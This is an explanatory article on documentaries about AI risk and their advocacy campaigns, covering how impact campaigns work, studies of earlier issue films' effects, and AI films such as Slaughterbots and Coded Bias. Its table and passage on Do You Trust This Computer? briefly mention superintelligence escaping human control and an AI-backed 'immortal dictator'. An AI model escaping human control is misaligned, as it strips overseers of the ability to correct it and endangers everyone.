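# Documentaries about AI risk and the advocacy campaigns attached to them

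## What an issue documentary and its campaign are

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a feature documentary about artificial intelligence by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. It ends with a call to action from Tristan Harris, co-founder of the US non-profit Center for Humane Technology (CHT), and a QR code linking to a website. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and severe critic of the film, describes this ending in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. Harris hopes the film will do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change and *The Social Dilemma* did for social media, according to WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026).

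Both of those earlier films are issue documentaries, which are non-fiction films whose makers want to change what viewers think or do about a public question. Such a film often comes with an impact campaign, which is organised work meant to turn viewing into action through screenings, guides, partner groups and websites. The call to action is the specific thing viewers are asked to do, in the film or on its website. Several films about the dangers of AI now have such campaigns. Whether they change anybody's mind, and whether the change lasts, are separate questions, and both are harder to answer than the film-makers' publicity would suggest.

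The dangers are of two kinds, existential and societal. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In *The AI Doc*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaks of what a review quoted by Techdirt calls the "abrupt extermination" of humanity. Societal risk from AI is serious harm short of that, such as mass unemployment, which the film also raises. A government can pay benefits to people out of work while it decides what to do next, but after extinction nobody would be left to try again.

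Audiences easily confuse AI's threat to jobs with its threat to human survival. WTOP News, for example, lists both war and mass unemployment as doomsday scenarios. But people worried about their jobs may want quite different laws from people worried about extinction, and a pollster who asks only whether people worry about AI will count both groups together.

### Who builds a campaign, and who pays

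The usual handbook for this work is the *Impact Field Guide*. Doc Society, a non-profit foundation based in London, New York and Amsterdam that supports documentary makers, drafted the first edition in 2013 and revised it in 2019. The guide is meant to encourage campaigns, and many of its success stories come from the people who ran them, so it is a better source on how campaigns are run than on how effective they are. According to the guide, a film team has to decide who needs to see the film, what those people should then do, and which partners and materials will get them to do it.

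The campaign generally has a separate budget from the film. Some public broadcasters forbid film-makers to spend production money on campaigning, and a few funders pay only for campaigning. Crowdfunding, a private investor and the Sundance Institute helped to pay for the production of *Escape Fire*, a film about American health care. The California Endowment and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, both health charities, appear only among the funders of its outreach.

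Funders most often told Doc Society that they support campaigns to advance changes they already want. The Fledgling Fund's *Where to Start When You Start Thinking About Impact* describes a growing interest in film among funders with a cause, who have also become more demanding about plans and proof of results. Many want to see a full campaign strategy before they commit to a project, according to Filmmaker Magazine. A team may therefore agree on its campaign's aims with a funder well before it finishes the film. There is nothing sinister in this, but it is fair to ask who paid for any issue documentary's campaign.

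Campaign budgets in Doc Society's case studies range from $53,000 to $2.6 million, the latter for *Bully*, a 2011 film about bullying in American schools. Most grants in its survey of funders were below $75,000, and a campaign as large as *Bully*'s would need about 35 grants of $75,000. Nine in ten of the film-makers Doc Society surveyed called fundraising a major challenge. Campaigns also need permission from distributors to show the film outside the normal channels. The Center for Media and Social Impact, which studies documentaries and their effects, found that distributors were more willing to help when the film might win a major award or the campaign was already funded.

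An impact producer runs the campaign. The BritDoc Foundation, now Doc Society, coined the term, according to POV's *What's in a Name* (2013). An ordinary producer takes a film from script to screen. The impact producer then devises the campaign's strategy, raises its money, secures partners, manages the work and evaluates it afterwards. Some are freelancers on contracts of a year or two, and some work for specialist firms. Doc Society reports that the impact producer is most commonly the film-maker, who may know the issue and the people best, have time to spare, or lack the money to hire anyone else.

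To choose partner groups, Doc Society advises film teams to draw up a long list of organisations working on the issue. For each one, the team considers whom it can reach, how closely its aims match the film's, whether it has worked with films before, and what kind of influence it has, such as lobbying power or a big mailing list. The team then writes down what it would ideally get from each group and approaches the most useful ones. The makers of *American Promise*, a documentary with an education campaign, signed up 66 national and 118 community organisations around its release.

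A good partner brings an audience that trusts it, and it will probably still exist after the film has left cinemas. Protect Our Defenders, a young advocacy group, took over the website and activities of *The Invisible War*, a documentary about sexual assault in the US military. The drawback is that a group that already campaigns on an issue will fill the seats with people who already care about it.

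Campaigners use discussion guides and hosted screenings because they believe people who watch alone at home tend to do nothing afterwards. At a hosted screening, a university, charity or union shows the film to its own people and holds a discussion afterwards, which is also a natural time to pass round a sign-up sheet. New York University held one for *The AI Doc* two days before the film's release, open to students and staff, with a question-and-answer session to follow, according to NYU Tisch's *Screening*. A discussion guide lets a host with no expertise run a screening. The guide for *Water Warriors*, a short film about a Canadian community's resistance to oil and gas exploration, is 32 pages long and includes discussion prompts, a sample agenda and background on the dispute.

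### The campaign funnel

A campaign loses people at every step between the cinema and lasting involvement. Campaigners picture this as a funnel, and the arithmetic is a product:

**lasting participants = viewers × share who visit the site × share who sign up × share still active later**

Each share applies only to the people left after the previous step. The table shows how the formula works for two campaigns, and all its numbers are invented.

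| Step | Wide release (invented) | Partner screenings (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Visit the site | 3%, or 30,000 | 20%, or 10,000 |
| Sign up | 20% of visitors, or 6,000 | 40% of visitors, or 4,000 |
| Still active after six months | 10% of sign-ups, or 600 | 25% of sign-ups, or 1,000 |

The wide release has twenty times the audience but ends with fewer participants. Because the terms multiply, a campaign that doubles the last share from 10% to 20% gains as much as one that adds another million viewers, and probably spends less. Overestimates multiply too, so if the team behind the wide release has guessed each of its three shares at twice the true figure, it will end up with 75 participants instead of the 600 it expected.

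Publicity tends to leave out the last share, which depends on somebody still being there to organise. Lee Hirsch, the director of *Bully*, had a campaign staff of six at its height. Later he was running the campaign mostly on his own, and he told Doc Society that he wished he had planned for the long term while money was plentiful. "Still active" also needs a definition before anyone can count it, because it could mean anything from opening an email to chairing a local meeting.

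A more serious weakness is that the formula doesn't distinguish new participants from people who were already active. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 900 of the 1,000 people left at the end of the partner screenings already volunteered for the partner group, while only 100 of the 600 from the wide release were active before. The partner screenings then recruited 100 new people and the wide release 500, which reverses the ranking. A campaign can rarely tell from its own records how many people it recruited, because a sign-up form doesn't show who would have joined anyway.

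### Four outcomes that people confuse

Even a perfect count of sign-ups would measure only one kind of effect. Caty Borum Chattoo, a researcher who has directed the Center for Media and Social Impact, told the International Documentary Association that she looks for effects on knowledge, attitudes and behaviours. For films about AI risk, the attitude that matters most is concern, and campaigners usually hope to change policy as well. That gives four outcomes to distinguish: knowledge, concern, behaviour and policy.

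Knowledge is what viewers can correctly report, such as what an AI company's model did in a particular safety test and under what conditions. Concern is how much the matter worries them. A film can raise concern while lowering knowledge if it frightens people with a false claim. Behaviour is what viewers do, such as writing to a legislator or joining a group. Policy is what a government or company changes in its rules.

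These often happen without one another. Plenty of people worry about an issue and do nothing about it, and a government may act on an issue that few voters have heard of. The makers of *Chasing Ice*, a documentary about melting glaciers, aimed a good part of their campaign at one Ohio congressman, Tiberi, with more than 90 screenings and a coalition of local groups to press him. Doc Society counts his eventual acknowledgement of the need to work together on climate change as a success. Whether or not that is right, national viewing figures would be a poor test of it.

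Viewing figures are still popular because they are easy to get. Doc Society warns that for a campaign that wants a new law, the size of the audience matters only if the team can connect that audience to pressure on lawmakers. That connection is hard to establish. On the day *The New York Times* released *Transgender, at War and in Love*, a short film about transgender people in the US military, the Air Force made it harder for commanders to discharge them. Fiona Dawson, who made the film with two colleagues, said that the directive must have been in preparation for some time and that the film had probably only nudged it forward, though even that is a guess.

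### Three ways to study an audience

The simplest way to find out how a film affected its viewers is to compare them with people who have not seen it. Self-selection biases this comparison, because people who choose to see a film about AI risk are likely to be worried about AI already. Suppose that 70% of viewers say they are worried, against 45% of everyone else. (The percentages here and below are again made up.) If 65% of the viewers were worried before they saw the film, it accounts for only 5 points of the 25-point difference. Screenings hosted by partner groups make the bias worse, for the reason already given.

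A before-and-after survey solves part of the problem by asking the same people the same questions before and after they see the film. It compares each viewer with their earlier self, so initial differences between viewers and other people no longer matter. But it cannot separate the film's effect from that of other events in between. If an AI company announces mass redundancies in the same week, concern will rise with or without a documentary. The questions can also affect the result, because people who have just told a researcher how they feel about AI may watch more attentively or guess which answer the researcher wants. Some viewers never return the second form, and they may well be the ones who found the film boring. The result also doesn't extend to people who would never have chosen to watch.

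A randomised trial is the best available way to isolate a film's effect. Researchers randomly assign people to watch either the film or something unrelated. With enough participants, the two groups will be nearly alike in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure, so any later difference between them is very probably due to the film. Suppose 45% of each group are worried about AI at the start, and bad news that week raises worry in both groups. By the end, 57% of those who saw the film are worried, compared with 51% of those who didn't, so the film's effect is 6 points. If researchers had surveyed only the film's viewers, before and after, they would have overestimated the effect at 12 points.

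Trials also have weaknesses. Participants may sit through a film they would have switched off at home, and it may affect them differently from people who paid for a ticket. Researchers often question participants within minutes of the end, when any effect is likely to be strongest. Asking again several months later costs more, and some participants drop out. A trial of individual viewers also misses any effect a film has on people who never saw it but read about it in newspapers or argued about it over dinner. Trials are of little use for measuring effects on policy because researchers can't randomly assign legislatures to watch a film, so that evidence has to come from dates, documents and the memories of those involved.

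## What earlier issue films did to their audiences, 1983 to 2015

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) gives an audience of about 100 million and a 62 share, meaning that 62% of the households watching television at that hour had it on. An audience that large can't have consisted mainly of people who already campaigned against nuclear weapons, so self-selection is less of a problem here than for a film in cinemas.

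Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, put the audience for *The Day After* lower, at over 80 million. Because everybody saw the film at the same time, they could run random national telephone surveys just before and after the broadcast that evening. The gap of a few hours left little time for other news to change anyone's mind, but it also meant that people answered before they had much time to think about the film or discuss it with many others. Crossen and colleagues called their results unexpected because many people had expected the film to shift attitudes to the arms race significantly.

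### Willingness and action

More research exists on *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), Al Gore's documentary about climate change and the film Harris hopes *The AI Doc* will match. In the months after its release, the share of Americans who blamed global warming on human activity rose from 41% to 50%, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in The Conversation's *Ten years on*. Those figures alone can't show how much the film contributed to the rise.

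Other researchers questioned viewers directly. Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied one sample of cinema-goers and another of students. After watching the film, people knew more, worried more and were more willing to cut their emissions. But The Conversation notes that this willingness had not necessarily led to action when Nolan asked about their behaviour a month later.

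*An inconvenient truth?* (Beattie, Sale and McGuire, 2011) reported a British experiment in which participants watched clips from the film. Afterwards, they felt more empowered and more motivated to change how they lived. The researchers were responding to an earlier survey in which better-informed people felt less responsible for global warming and less concerned about it. That survey could not establish whether information had lowered people's concern, and the experiment gave no sign that a well-made film does so. However, the experiment measured motivation, which Nolan's follow-up had found to be a poor guide to what people do.

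Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, studied purchases of voluntary carbon offsets instead of questionnaire answers. These offsets are payments towards projects such as renewable energy or tree planting, meant to cancel out the buyer's emissions. Carbonfund, a non-profit retailer, gave him records of 12,902 purchases between March 2006 and March 2008, each with a date and a zip code. The film's distributor supplied the 1,389 zip codes where cinemas had shown it.

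Jacobsen treated every zip code within 10 miles of one of these cinemas as exposed to the film and used the rest for comparison. Economists call his method difference-in-differences:

**effect = change in purchases near the cinemas − change in purchases farther away**

People near the cinemas bought more offsets in any month, at 0.149 per zip code compared with 0.067 elsewhere. Subtracting the change in purchases farther away from the change near the cinemas removes this usual difference, along with the effect of anything that raised purchases equally everywhere, such as a national news story. In June and July 2006, the two months after the film opened, purchases near the cinemas rose 50% relative to purchases farther away. By the third month, the gap was back to its usual size.

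This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, since people spent real money and had no reason to try to please a researcher. The main doubt is that the distributor chose where to show the film. People near those cinemas may have reacted more strongly than others to that summer's climate news, and the subtraction would then count their reaction as an effect of the film. The result is also small in absolute terms. Carbonfund's sales averaged about 516 a month nationwide, so a 50% rise over two months comes to a few hundred extra purchases at most.

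Jacobsen studied purchases of carbon offsets because they had a fair chance of showing an effect. If 2% of the people in a zip code saw the film and each of them used 10% less electricity, total consumption would fall by 0.2%, which is too little to detect. Finding no change in electricity use would therefore not show that the film had no effect. A rise in offset purchases, however, is weak evidence of any change in how people drive or heat their homes.

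Most of Carbonfund's offsets covered one year, so buyers whom the film had permanently persuaded would have needed to buy another in June or July 2007. Jacobsen found little evidence that they did.

### Matching viewers with similar non-viewers

Researchers can compare places only if a film opens in some and not in others. For *Food, Inc.*, a documentary about the American food industry, they compared people instead. Participant Media, a production company, asked the Norman Lear Center at the University of Southern California to measure the effect of its own film, according to the center's *Changing Appetites & Changing Minds*. More than 20,000 people took the center's survey.

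The centre used propensity score matching to deal with self-selection, and The State of SIE describes the method in the researchers' own words. They first use each person's other answers to estimate how likely that person was to have seen the film. Then they pair each viewer with a non-viewer who was about equally likely to have seen it, and compare the two groups. In an invented example, a teacher who buys organic vegetables and once signed a food safety petition has seen *Food, Inc.*, and people like her had a 60% chance of seeing it. She is paired with someone who also had about a 60% chance but didn't see it. If she now shops at a farmers' market and her match doesn't, her interest in food is no longer the obvious explanation.

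USC Annenberg's *Research study finds that a film can have a measurable impact* compared viewers with non-viewers who were nearly identical on 17 traits, including interest in sustainable agriculture and past efforts to improve food safety. The viewers were significantly more likely to shop at a farmers' market, eat healthily, consistently buy organic or sustainable food, and urge friends to learn about food safety.

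Matching can only balance what the questionnaire asked about. Someone who has just resolved to eat better may well rent a film about food and start going to the farmers' market in the same month. If no question picks up that resolution, the researchers will attribute the change to the film. They could also have underestimated the film's effect. Viewers described themselves after seeing it, so it may already have been partly responsible for their interest in sustainable agriculture. In that case, the researchers would have paired them with unusually keen non-viewers. It is not known which error is larger. The behaviour was also self-reported, by an audience that liked the film very much. Participant's *Research Study Finds That A Film Can Have A Measurable Impact* reported that over half of the viewers in the study called it life-changing.

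Later experiments give some idea of how far such reports can be trusted. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, by Mathur and colleagues, describes three randomised trials, with between 217 and 574 participants each, of a film that gives health, environmental and animal welfare reasons for eating less meat. The first trial disguised its purpose and asked people 12 days later what they had eaten. Those who had seen the film reported eating less meat than those who hadn't, but the difference was under an ounce a week, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 ounces less to 5 ounces more. The trial doesn't refute the *Food, Inc.* study, because it used a different film and its viewers hadn't chosen to watch it. But it does make two other explanations for that study's findings look serious, that viewers gave the answers they thought were expected and that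 they were already interested in the subject.

### How long the effects last

*The Age of Stupid* (2009) is a British film in which an old man in a ruined 2055 watches footage from 2008 and asks why nobody acted in time. Its makers wanted "to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists". For *Lights, camera … action?* (2011), Howell approached people at random in the foyer of an Edinburgh cinema during the film's opening days and surveyed 241 of them just before and just after they saw it. She surveyed 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later. For *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications* (2014), she contacted them again in June 2010, about 15 months after the screening, and 104 replied. The table gives the percentage of those 104 who agreed with each statement.

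| Statement | Before | Just after | 10–14 weeks | About 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel motivated to try to do something | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| I can do something to prevent it getting worse | 89.2 | 94.1 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| I do as much as I can | 66.0 | 52.0 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| It's worth lobbying politicians | 89.1 | 88.3 | 83.7 | 79.9 |

Some changes look small because the table counts only how many viewers agreed, while Howell tested how strongly they agreed, using a seven-point scale. On that test, motivation and the sense of being able to do something both rose after the film but returned to their starting levels by the first follow-up. The share of viewers who thought they were doing all they could fell by 14 percentage points, then recovered almost completely.

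Belief in lobbying ended lower than it began. Howell suggests that the scandal over British MPs' expenses, which broke between the screening and the first follow-up, may explain this. She couldn't check because she had no control group of people who hadn't seen the film. She also couldn't rule out that concern about climate change would have fallen further without the film, in which case the film had some lasting effect that her figures don't show.

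The audience was also unusual. Before the film started, 82% were already very concerned about climate change, the highest rating on the survey, so their concern had little room to rise. 62% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigns on climate change, and 36% were actively involved in such a group. Howell counted the actions, such as driving less, that viewers attributed to the film. Five of the 11 who had been taking few actions before reported many such actions, compared with none of the 19 who had been taking the most. These groups are tiny, but the results suggest that the film worked best on people who had been doing little, few of whom bought tickets.

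Howell's most useful test concerned flying, which the film condemns at length. Of the people who completed the study, 20 had said at the first follow-up that because of the film they would holiday without flying in 2009. Nine of them flew. Based on how many people in the sample flew, Howell would have expected 10 to do so if their intentions had made no difference. People who had decided against flying for other reasons were much more likely to stick to their decision.

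She also found that viewers misremembered the film's influence. At the first follow-up, 4% said they had switched to a green electricity tariff because of the film. A year later 13% did, and the increase wasn't mainly due to new switchers. Many who had first given other reasons for their actions now credited the film. Impact reports are open to the same error when they ask supporters years later what a film inspired them to do and have no earlier answers for comparison.

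### *Gasland* and the towns that banned fracking

None of these studies traced a film's effects on politics. The best attempt to do so concerns *Gasland* (2010), Josh Fox's documentary about fracking, the extraction of natural gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. In its most famous scenes, people living near gas wells set fire to their tap water. Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015) asked in *No Fracking Way!* whether the film changed public discussion, whether local screenings led to protests, and whether the protests led to bans on fracking.

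To measure the national discussion, the researchers tracked internet searches, Twitter messages and newspaper articles month by month. Google searches for "Gasland" outnumbered searches for "fracking" in June and July 2010, after HBO broadcast the film. Twitter messages about fracking increased by about 6% after the broadcast and 9% after the film's Oscar nomination, each compared with the month before. More than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking in June 2010 also mentioned *Gasland*.

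The content of the discussion changed less. After the broadcast, "water" rose from 1.2% to 1.6% of all words in Twitter messages about fracking, but fell from 2% to 1.1% in newspapers. Twitter mentions of bans and moratoria didn't change after the broadcast, though they doubled, from a very low level, after the nomination. All of this compares before and after in one country, with no control. Drilling in the Marcellus Shale, the gas-bearing rock under much of the north-eastern United States, grew nearly thirteenfold between 2007 and 2015, so people would have talked about fracking more in any case. The sharp peaks around the broadcast and the nomination are good evidence that the film drew attention, but weaker evidence that it caused the long rise that followed.

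The more ambitious local analysis covers all 3,322 cities and towns in Pennsylvania, Ohio, New York and West Virginia on each of 1,038 days from July 2010 to May 2013. Fox supplied a list of screenings, which local people and non-profit groups had held in libraries, schools and cinemas. The list of anti-fracking events came from the calendar of an activist website, MarcellusProtest.org, and the events ranged from street demonstrations to college debates. The dates of bans came mostly from Food & Water Watch, a campaign group.

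Vasi and colleagues then estimated how a screening within five miles changed a town's rate of protest events, holding constant its population, voting record, income, unemployment, distance from gas wells and number of non-profit groups, among other things. In the two months after one nearby screening, not counting the day itself, a town held events at about 1.45 times the usual rate (*e*^0.375, where 0.375 is the model's coefficient). When they assumed that the effect lasted four months, the figure fell to about 1.19 times (*e*^0.171). Both results were statistically significant, and the effect did not last much longer than four months.

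On the day of a screening, the rate of events against fracking was about 14 times the usual rate. I give this figure very little weight because a screening put on by activists could itself count as such an event.

Protests came before bans, and towns with more protests were significantly more likely to pass a ban. Screenings also predicted bans, with a coefficient of 0.634. When Vasi and colleagues added protests to the model, the coefficient fell to 0.511 and narrowly missed the usual threshold of significance. They concluded that screenings affected bans only through the protests they helped to start.

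The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. About four-fifths of the link between screenings and bans remained after the researchers accounted for protests, and the remaining estimate only narrowly misses statistical significance. The figures are about as consistent with a direct effect, perhaps on a councillor in the audience, as with no direct effect. Some councillors were involved in screenings, as council members in New York and Pittsburgh organised them.

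It is harder to tell whether the screenings caused protests at all, because they weren't assigned at random. Some were Fox's idea, while others took place at the request of local people, who were presumably already concerned about drilling. If a gas company applies to drill outside a town in March, residents may show *Gasland* in April and protest in May, but they might have protested without the film. The controls don't help much, because most of them describe a town's general characteristics, not how angry its residents were that spring. A flare-up of local anger would also fade after a few months, just as the effect did.

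To address this problem, the researchers compared towns that had held screenings with similar towns that had not, and again found more protests within two months. This deals with the objection that screenings took place in towns where protests were likely anyway, but not the objection about timing. The number of observations, nearly 3.5 million town-days, doesn't resolve the timing objection either. Settling the matter would have required offering free screenings to randomly chosen towns.

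Even then, it would be unclear whether the film itself had made the difference. A screening brings worried neighbours together for an evening, often with an organiser at the front, and a lecture might have achieved something similar. This hardly matters to a campaign if people come for the film and would have skipped the lecture, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether films persuade. Screenings probably helped people who were ready to organise, for a few months, but the study can't separate the effect of the film from that of the organising. The film was also unusually successful. Vasi and colleagues point out that most of the hundreds of political documentaries released each year generate very little discussion or activism.

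Other studies also found short-lived effects. Offset sales were back to normal by the third month after *An Inconvenient Truth* opened, and viewers of *The Age of Stupid* had lost their new motivation by the first follow-up, 10 to 14 weeks after seeing the film. These are different measures from different countries, and no study sampled often enough to date the decline exactly. Still, no long follow-up of a film discussed here found a lasting change that could confidently be attributed to the film. The *Food, Inc.* study compared people at only one time, so it can't show whether any effect lasted.

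A ban doesn't fade in the same way, because an ordinance stays in force after the people who demanded it have moved on. More than 240 municipalities in the Marcellus region had passed bans by the time Vasi and colleagues wrote, though three councils later repealed theirs. So a film that draws attention only briefly can still have a lasting effect if people get a rule passed during that time.

Towns with more non-profit groups of all kinds held more protests and passed more bans, but the number of environmental groups made no measurable difference. Many of the protest organisations were improvised coalitions of citizens who already knew one another. A ban in a neighbouring town also made a ban more likely. The HBO broadcast reached up to 3 million people, by the producers' count, and the local screenings about 150,000, but the screenings gave people a chance to arrange a further meeting, which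 the broadcast did not.

### A nearby harm and a forecast one

Fracking suits this kind of campaign because viewers of *Gasland* could see the harm on screen, look for it in their own kitchens, and go to a nearby town council that had some power to act. Campaigners against nuclear war in 1983 had no existing harm of that kind to show their neighbours, and town councils had no power to prevent a war.

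The film's claims were easy to see, but they were disputed. Vasi and colleagues wrote in 2015 that no research had conclusively proved fracking dangerous, and the gas industry called the film misleading, as Hart Energy's *Study* reports. The industry helped to promote one film in reply, *Truthland*, and another, *FrackNation*, attacked Fox's evidence. DeSmog (2015) describes how a website run by a former staff member of Energy in Depth, a pro-fracking group, derided the sociologists' study too. But both sides were at least arguing about particular wells, where people could test the water.

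The *Gasland* data also suggest that nearby harm does not always lead people to act. Towns close to active wells held fewer protests than others, and a known case of water contamination nearby made no significant difference. Protest was more likely in towns above the shale, even if no one had drilled there yet. Vasi and colleagues explain that people beside the wells often earned money from them or had signed agreements not to speak. Much of the opposition therefore came from places where harm was predicted but had not yet happened. This prediction was distinctive because it named a place and people there could prevent the harm.

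Viewers of *The Age of Stupid* had a forecast without either advantage. Just after the film, 71% of them put the chance of worldwide devastation by 2055 at roughly two in three or higher, so disbelief was not what held them back. But Howell notes that neither the film nor the leaflet that cinemas handed out with it explained how to lobby a politician. The film's director launched a separate campaign for cutting emissions, partly to supply the missing advice, more than five months after the film opened. By then the effect on motivation had gone. The two films differ in too many other ways for this to count as a test, but it is a reason not to assume that people who accept a frightening forecast will know what to do about it.

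The risks in films about AI fall on both sides of this distinction. A company's plan to replace its call-centre staff has a location, a date and a manager to complain to, so activists could use a film about it much as they used *Gasland*. Human extinction has none of these, and there is no earlier case to check the claim against. A campaign about existential risk from AI therefore has to tell viewers where to go and whom to pressure, and it may have only a few months after the screening to do so.

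## AI films and their campaigns before ChatGPT, 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2020, four films warned the public about AI, and their makers varied widely in how much guidance they gave viewers on what to do next. Three are feature documentaries. The fourth, *Slaughterbots*, is a short fiction film, included for contrast because campaigners made it for a single purpose.

| Film | Danger shown | Who speaks | What viewers should do | Where they should go |
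|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* (2017) | Small armed drones that pick their own targets | Actors, then an AI researcher | Support a ban | A campaign website |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) | Superintelligence that escapes human control, and manipulation by data | Elon Musk, AI researchers, writers | Watch and pay attention | The film's own website, to stream it |
| *Coded Bias* (2020) | Face recognition that works badly on dark-skinned people, especially women | Joy Buolamwini, other researchers, campaigners | Become advocates | A toolkit and the Algorithmic Justice League |
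| *The Social Dilemma* (2020) | Manipulation, polarisation and harm to teenagers | Mostly former technology employees, with acted scenes | Change their habits, hold discussions, back regulation | The film's website, the Center for Humane Technology and other groups |

### A short film for one meeting

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a one-page outline for *Slaughterbots*, but he told Crowder (2017) in an interview that not much of it survived. The production company came up with the main narrative device, in which a chief executive presents the weapon to an audience like any other new product. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic and existential risk from powerful technologies, funded the film.

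In *Slaughterbots*, swarms of tiny armed drones carry out assassinations and terrorist attacks, according to *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), from Russell's own research centre, CHAI. Russell then appears as himself to say that time to act is running out. The call to action, quoted on shortfil.ms' *Slaughterbots* page, tells viewers who don't want this future to visit a website about autonomous weapons.

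The campaigners chose diplomats as their first audience. More than 70 countries took part in a United Nations meeting on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva from 13 to 17 November 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute (2017). Russell and the institute screened the film there that week, at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Common Dreams (2017) reports that they wanted to put more pressure on the government experts at the talks. The *Chasing Ice* campaign took the same approach with its screenings for one Ohio congressman.

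The week ended with a report and no ban. This is only weak evidence that the film failed, because the convention under which the experts met works by consensus, so one reluctant government can block a treaty even if a film has persuaded many others. Four years later the institute was still campaigning, with a sequel. By then more than 250 organisations had signed its pledge not to take part in or support the development of such weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute (2021). But the pledge binds only its signatories, and the organisations most willing to sign probably had no plans to build the weapons.

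Fiction let Russell show an event that had not happened without making a false claim about the present. But viewers could not judge from the story how near such weapons were and had to rely on Russell's closing words, so his standing as a researcher is an important part of the film.

### An existential warning with nothing to sign

Russell appears again in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a 78-minute documentary by Chris Paine, who had earlier made *Who Killed the Electric Car?*. So does Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. DocPlay's cast list also includes Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who has long played down fears of hostile AI, and Alexander Nix, who ran the political data firm Cambridge Analytica. The film covers both societal and existential risk, but it was Musk's warning that made the news.

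Musk warns in the film that whoever develops "godlike digital super-intelligence" could take over the world. He also speaks of "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape" (Fortune, 2018). Concentrated power is usually a societal risk, because dictators die and their successors can be overthrown. A dictatorship that could never end would be an existential risk even if nobody died, because humanity would permanently lose control over its future.

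Musk was an interviewee in the film, its most famous promoter and the man who paid for its free streaming release. The film premiered on Thursday 5 April 2018. "I'm paying for it to be seen to the world for free this weekend," he said in a statement carried by BroadwayWorld's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER Documentary Now Streaming Online for Free* (2018). According to that announcement, the offer would end at midnight on Saturday, but Musk's tweet on the Friday and GeekWire both gave Sunday night. Afterwards, viewers could rent or buy the film on its website.

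Musk's payment removed the ticket price as a barrier to a wider audience, but it didn't remove self-selection. Many people will have heard about the offer from Musk, and they presumably already took an interest in what he thought. He also had a commercial interest in the subject. Fortune pointed out that Tesla, his car company, was experimenting with AI. In 2023 he founded an AI company, xAI.

Musk said that he wanted a lot of people to see the film and that "we should be paying close attention" to its subject. The free weekend release doesn't appear to have come with a petition, a bill or a group to join, so viewers persuaded by the film had no obvious next step. *The Age of Stupid* had left its viewers in much the same position in 2009. Paine's viewers were worse off in one respect, because in 2018 there was hardly any proposed legislation on superintelligence for them to support.

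### A test that anyone could repeat

*Coded Bias*, directed by Shalini Kantayya, is about a harm that was already happening. It opens with Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovering that face-recognition software did not detect her face. Buolamwini is Black, and the software detected her when she put on a white mask. By the end of the film, she has founded an advocacy group, the Algorithmic Justice League, and testified before Congress, as Stanford HAI's *Coded Bias* (2020) recounts.

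The mask scene is a good opening, but it tests only one person. Buolamwini's formal test, published with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in 2018 as *Gender Shades*, was much stronger evidence. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and labelled each one by gender and skin type. They then tested whether commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could correctly classify each face as a man's or a woman's. Random guessing would have been wrong about half the time. No program was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but the worst program was wrong 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women.

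A single accuracy figure for everyone would have hidden the problem. If a hypothetical program made no errors on 900 lighter-skinned faces and 30 errors on 100 darker-skinned ones, its maker could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru chose photographs in which the groups were closer in size, and reported results for each group separately.

Viewers could still misunderstand what the test measured. Finding a face in a picture, guessing the person's gender and matching the face to a name are three different tasks, and a program may do one well and another badly. The British police trials that the film also covers involved matching. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, monitors those trials in the film, according to PBS's *Coded Bias*. The results for gender are a good reason to test police systems for the same fault, but they don't show those systems'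 error rate. Carlo's objection to police surveillance would still apply if the program were perfectly accurate, and that accuracy might even make the surveillance worse.

The Coded Bias Action Toolkit, which draws on the work of the Algorithmic Justice League, Big Brother Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union, tells readers that they needn't be experts and suggests ways to start a discussion or press for change. On its page about *Coded Bias*, the league asks people to sign up, donate and share its policy proposals. The film and the league had unusually close ties for a documentary and its partner group, since the film's plot is the league's founding.

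Kantayya's team also drafted a Declaration of Data Rights as Human Rights and took it to partners including Amnesty International and Color of Change, a racial justice organisation. In Firelight Media's *Beyond Resilience*, Kantayya says the declaration had more than 800 signatures. She also describes plans to screen the film for Democrats in Congress, but no results at that point. Eight hundred signatures is very few for a petition, but a document for partner groups to carry into legislators' offices might not need many more.

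No good evidence ties a particular law to *Coded Bias*. San Francisco passed the best-known early ban, which stopped its own agencies from using face recognition, in May 2019, about eight months before the film premiered. The film more plausibly influenced the US Internal Revenue Service, which decided in February 2022 to stop using face recognition to identify people who logged in to its website. The Algorithmic Justice League had started a petition against the system and, with other groups, had written to legislators about it. *Coded Bias* had made the league better known over the previous two years, which may have helped the petition, but the league and its allies made the demand and would have had a strong case without the film.

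The Algorithmic Justice League was still running the campaign for *Coded Bias* five years on, with a world tour that included a screening in Kenya, according to its *Coded Bias 5th Anniversary World Tour*.

### A new organisation and its film

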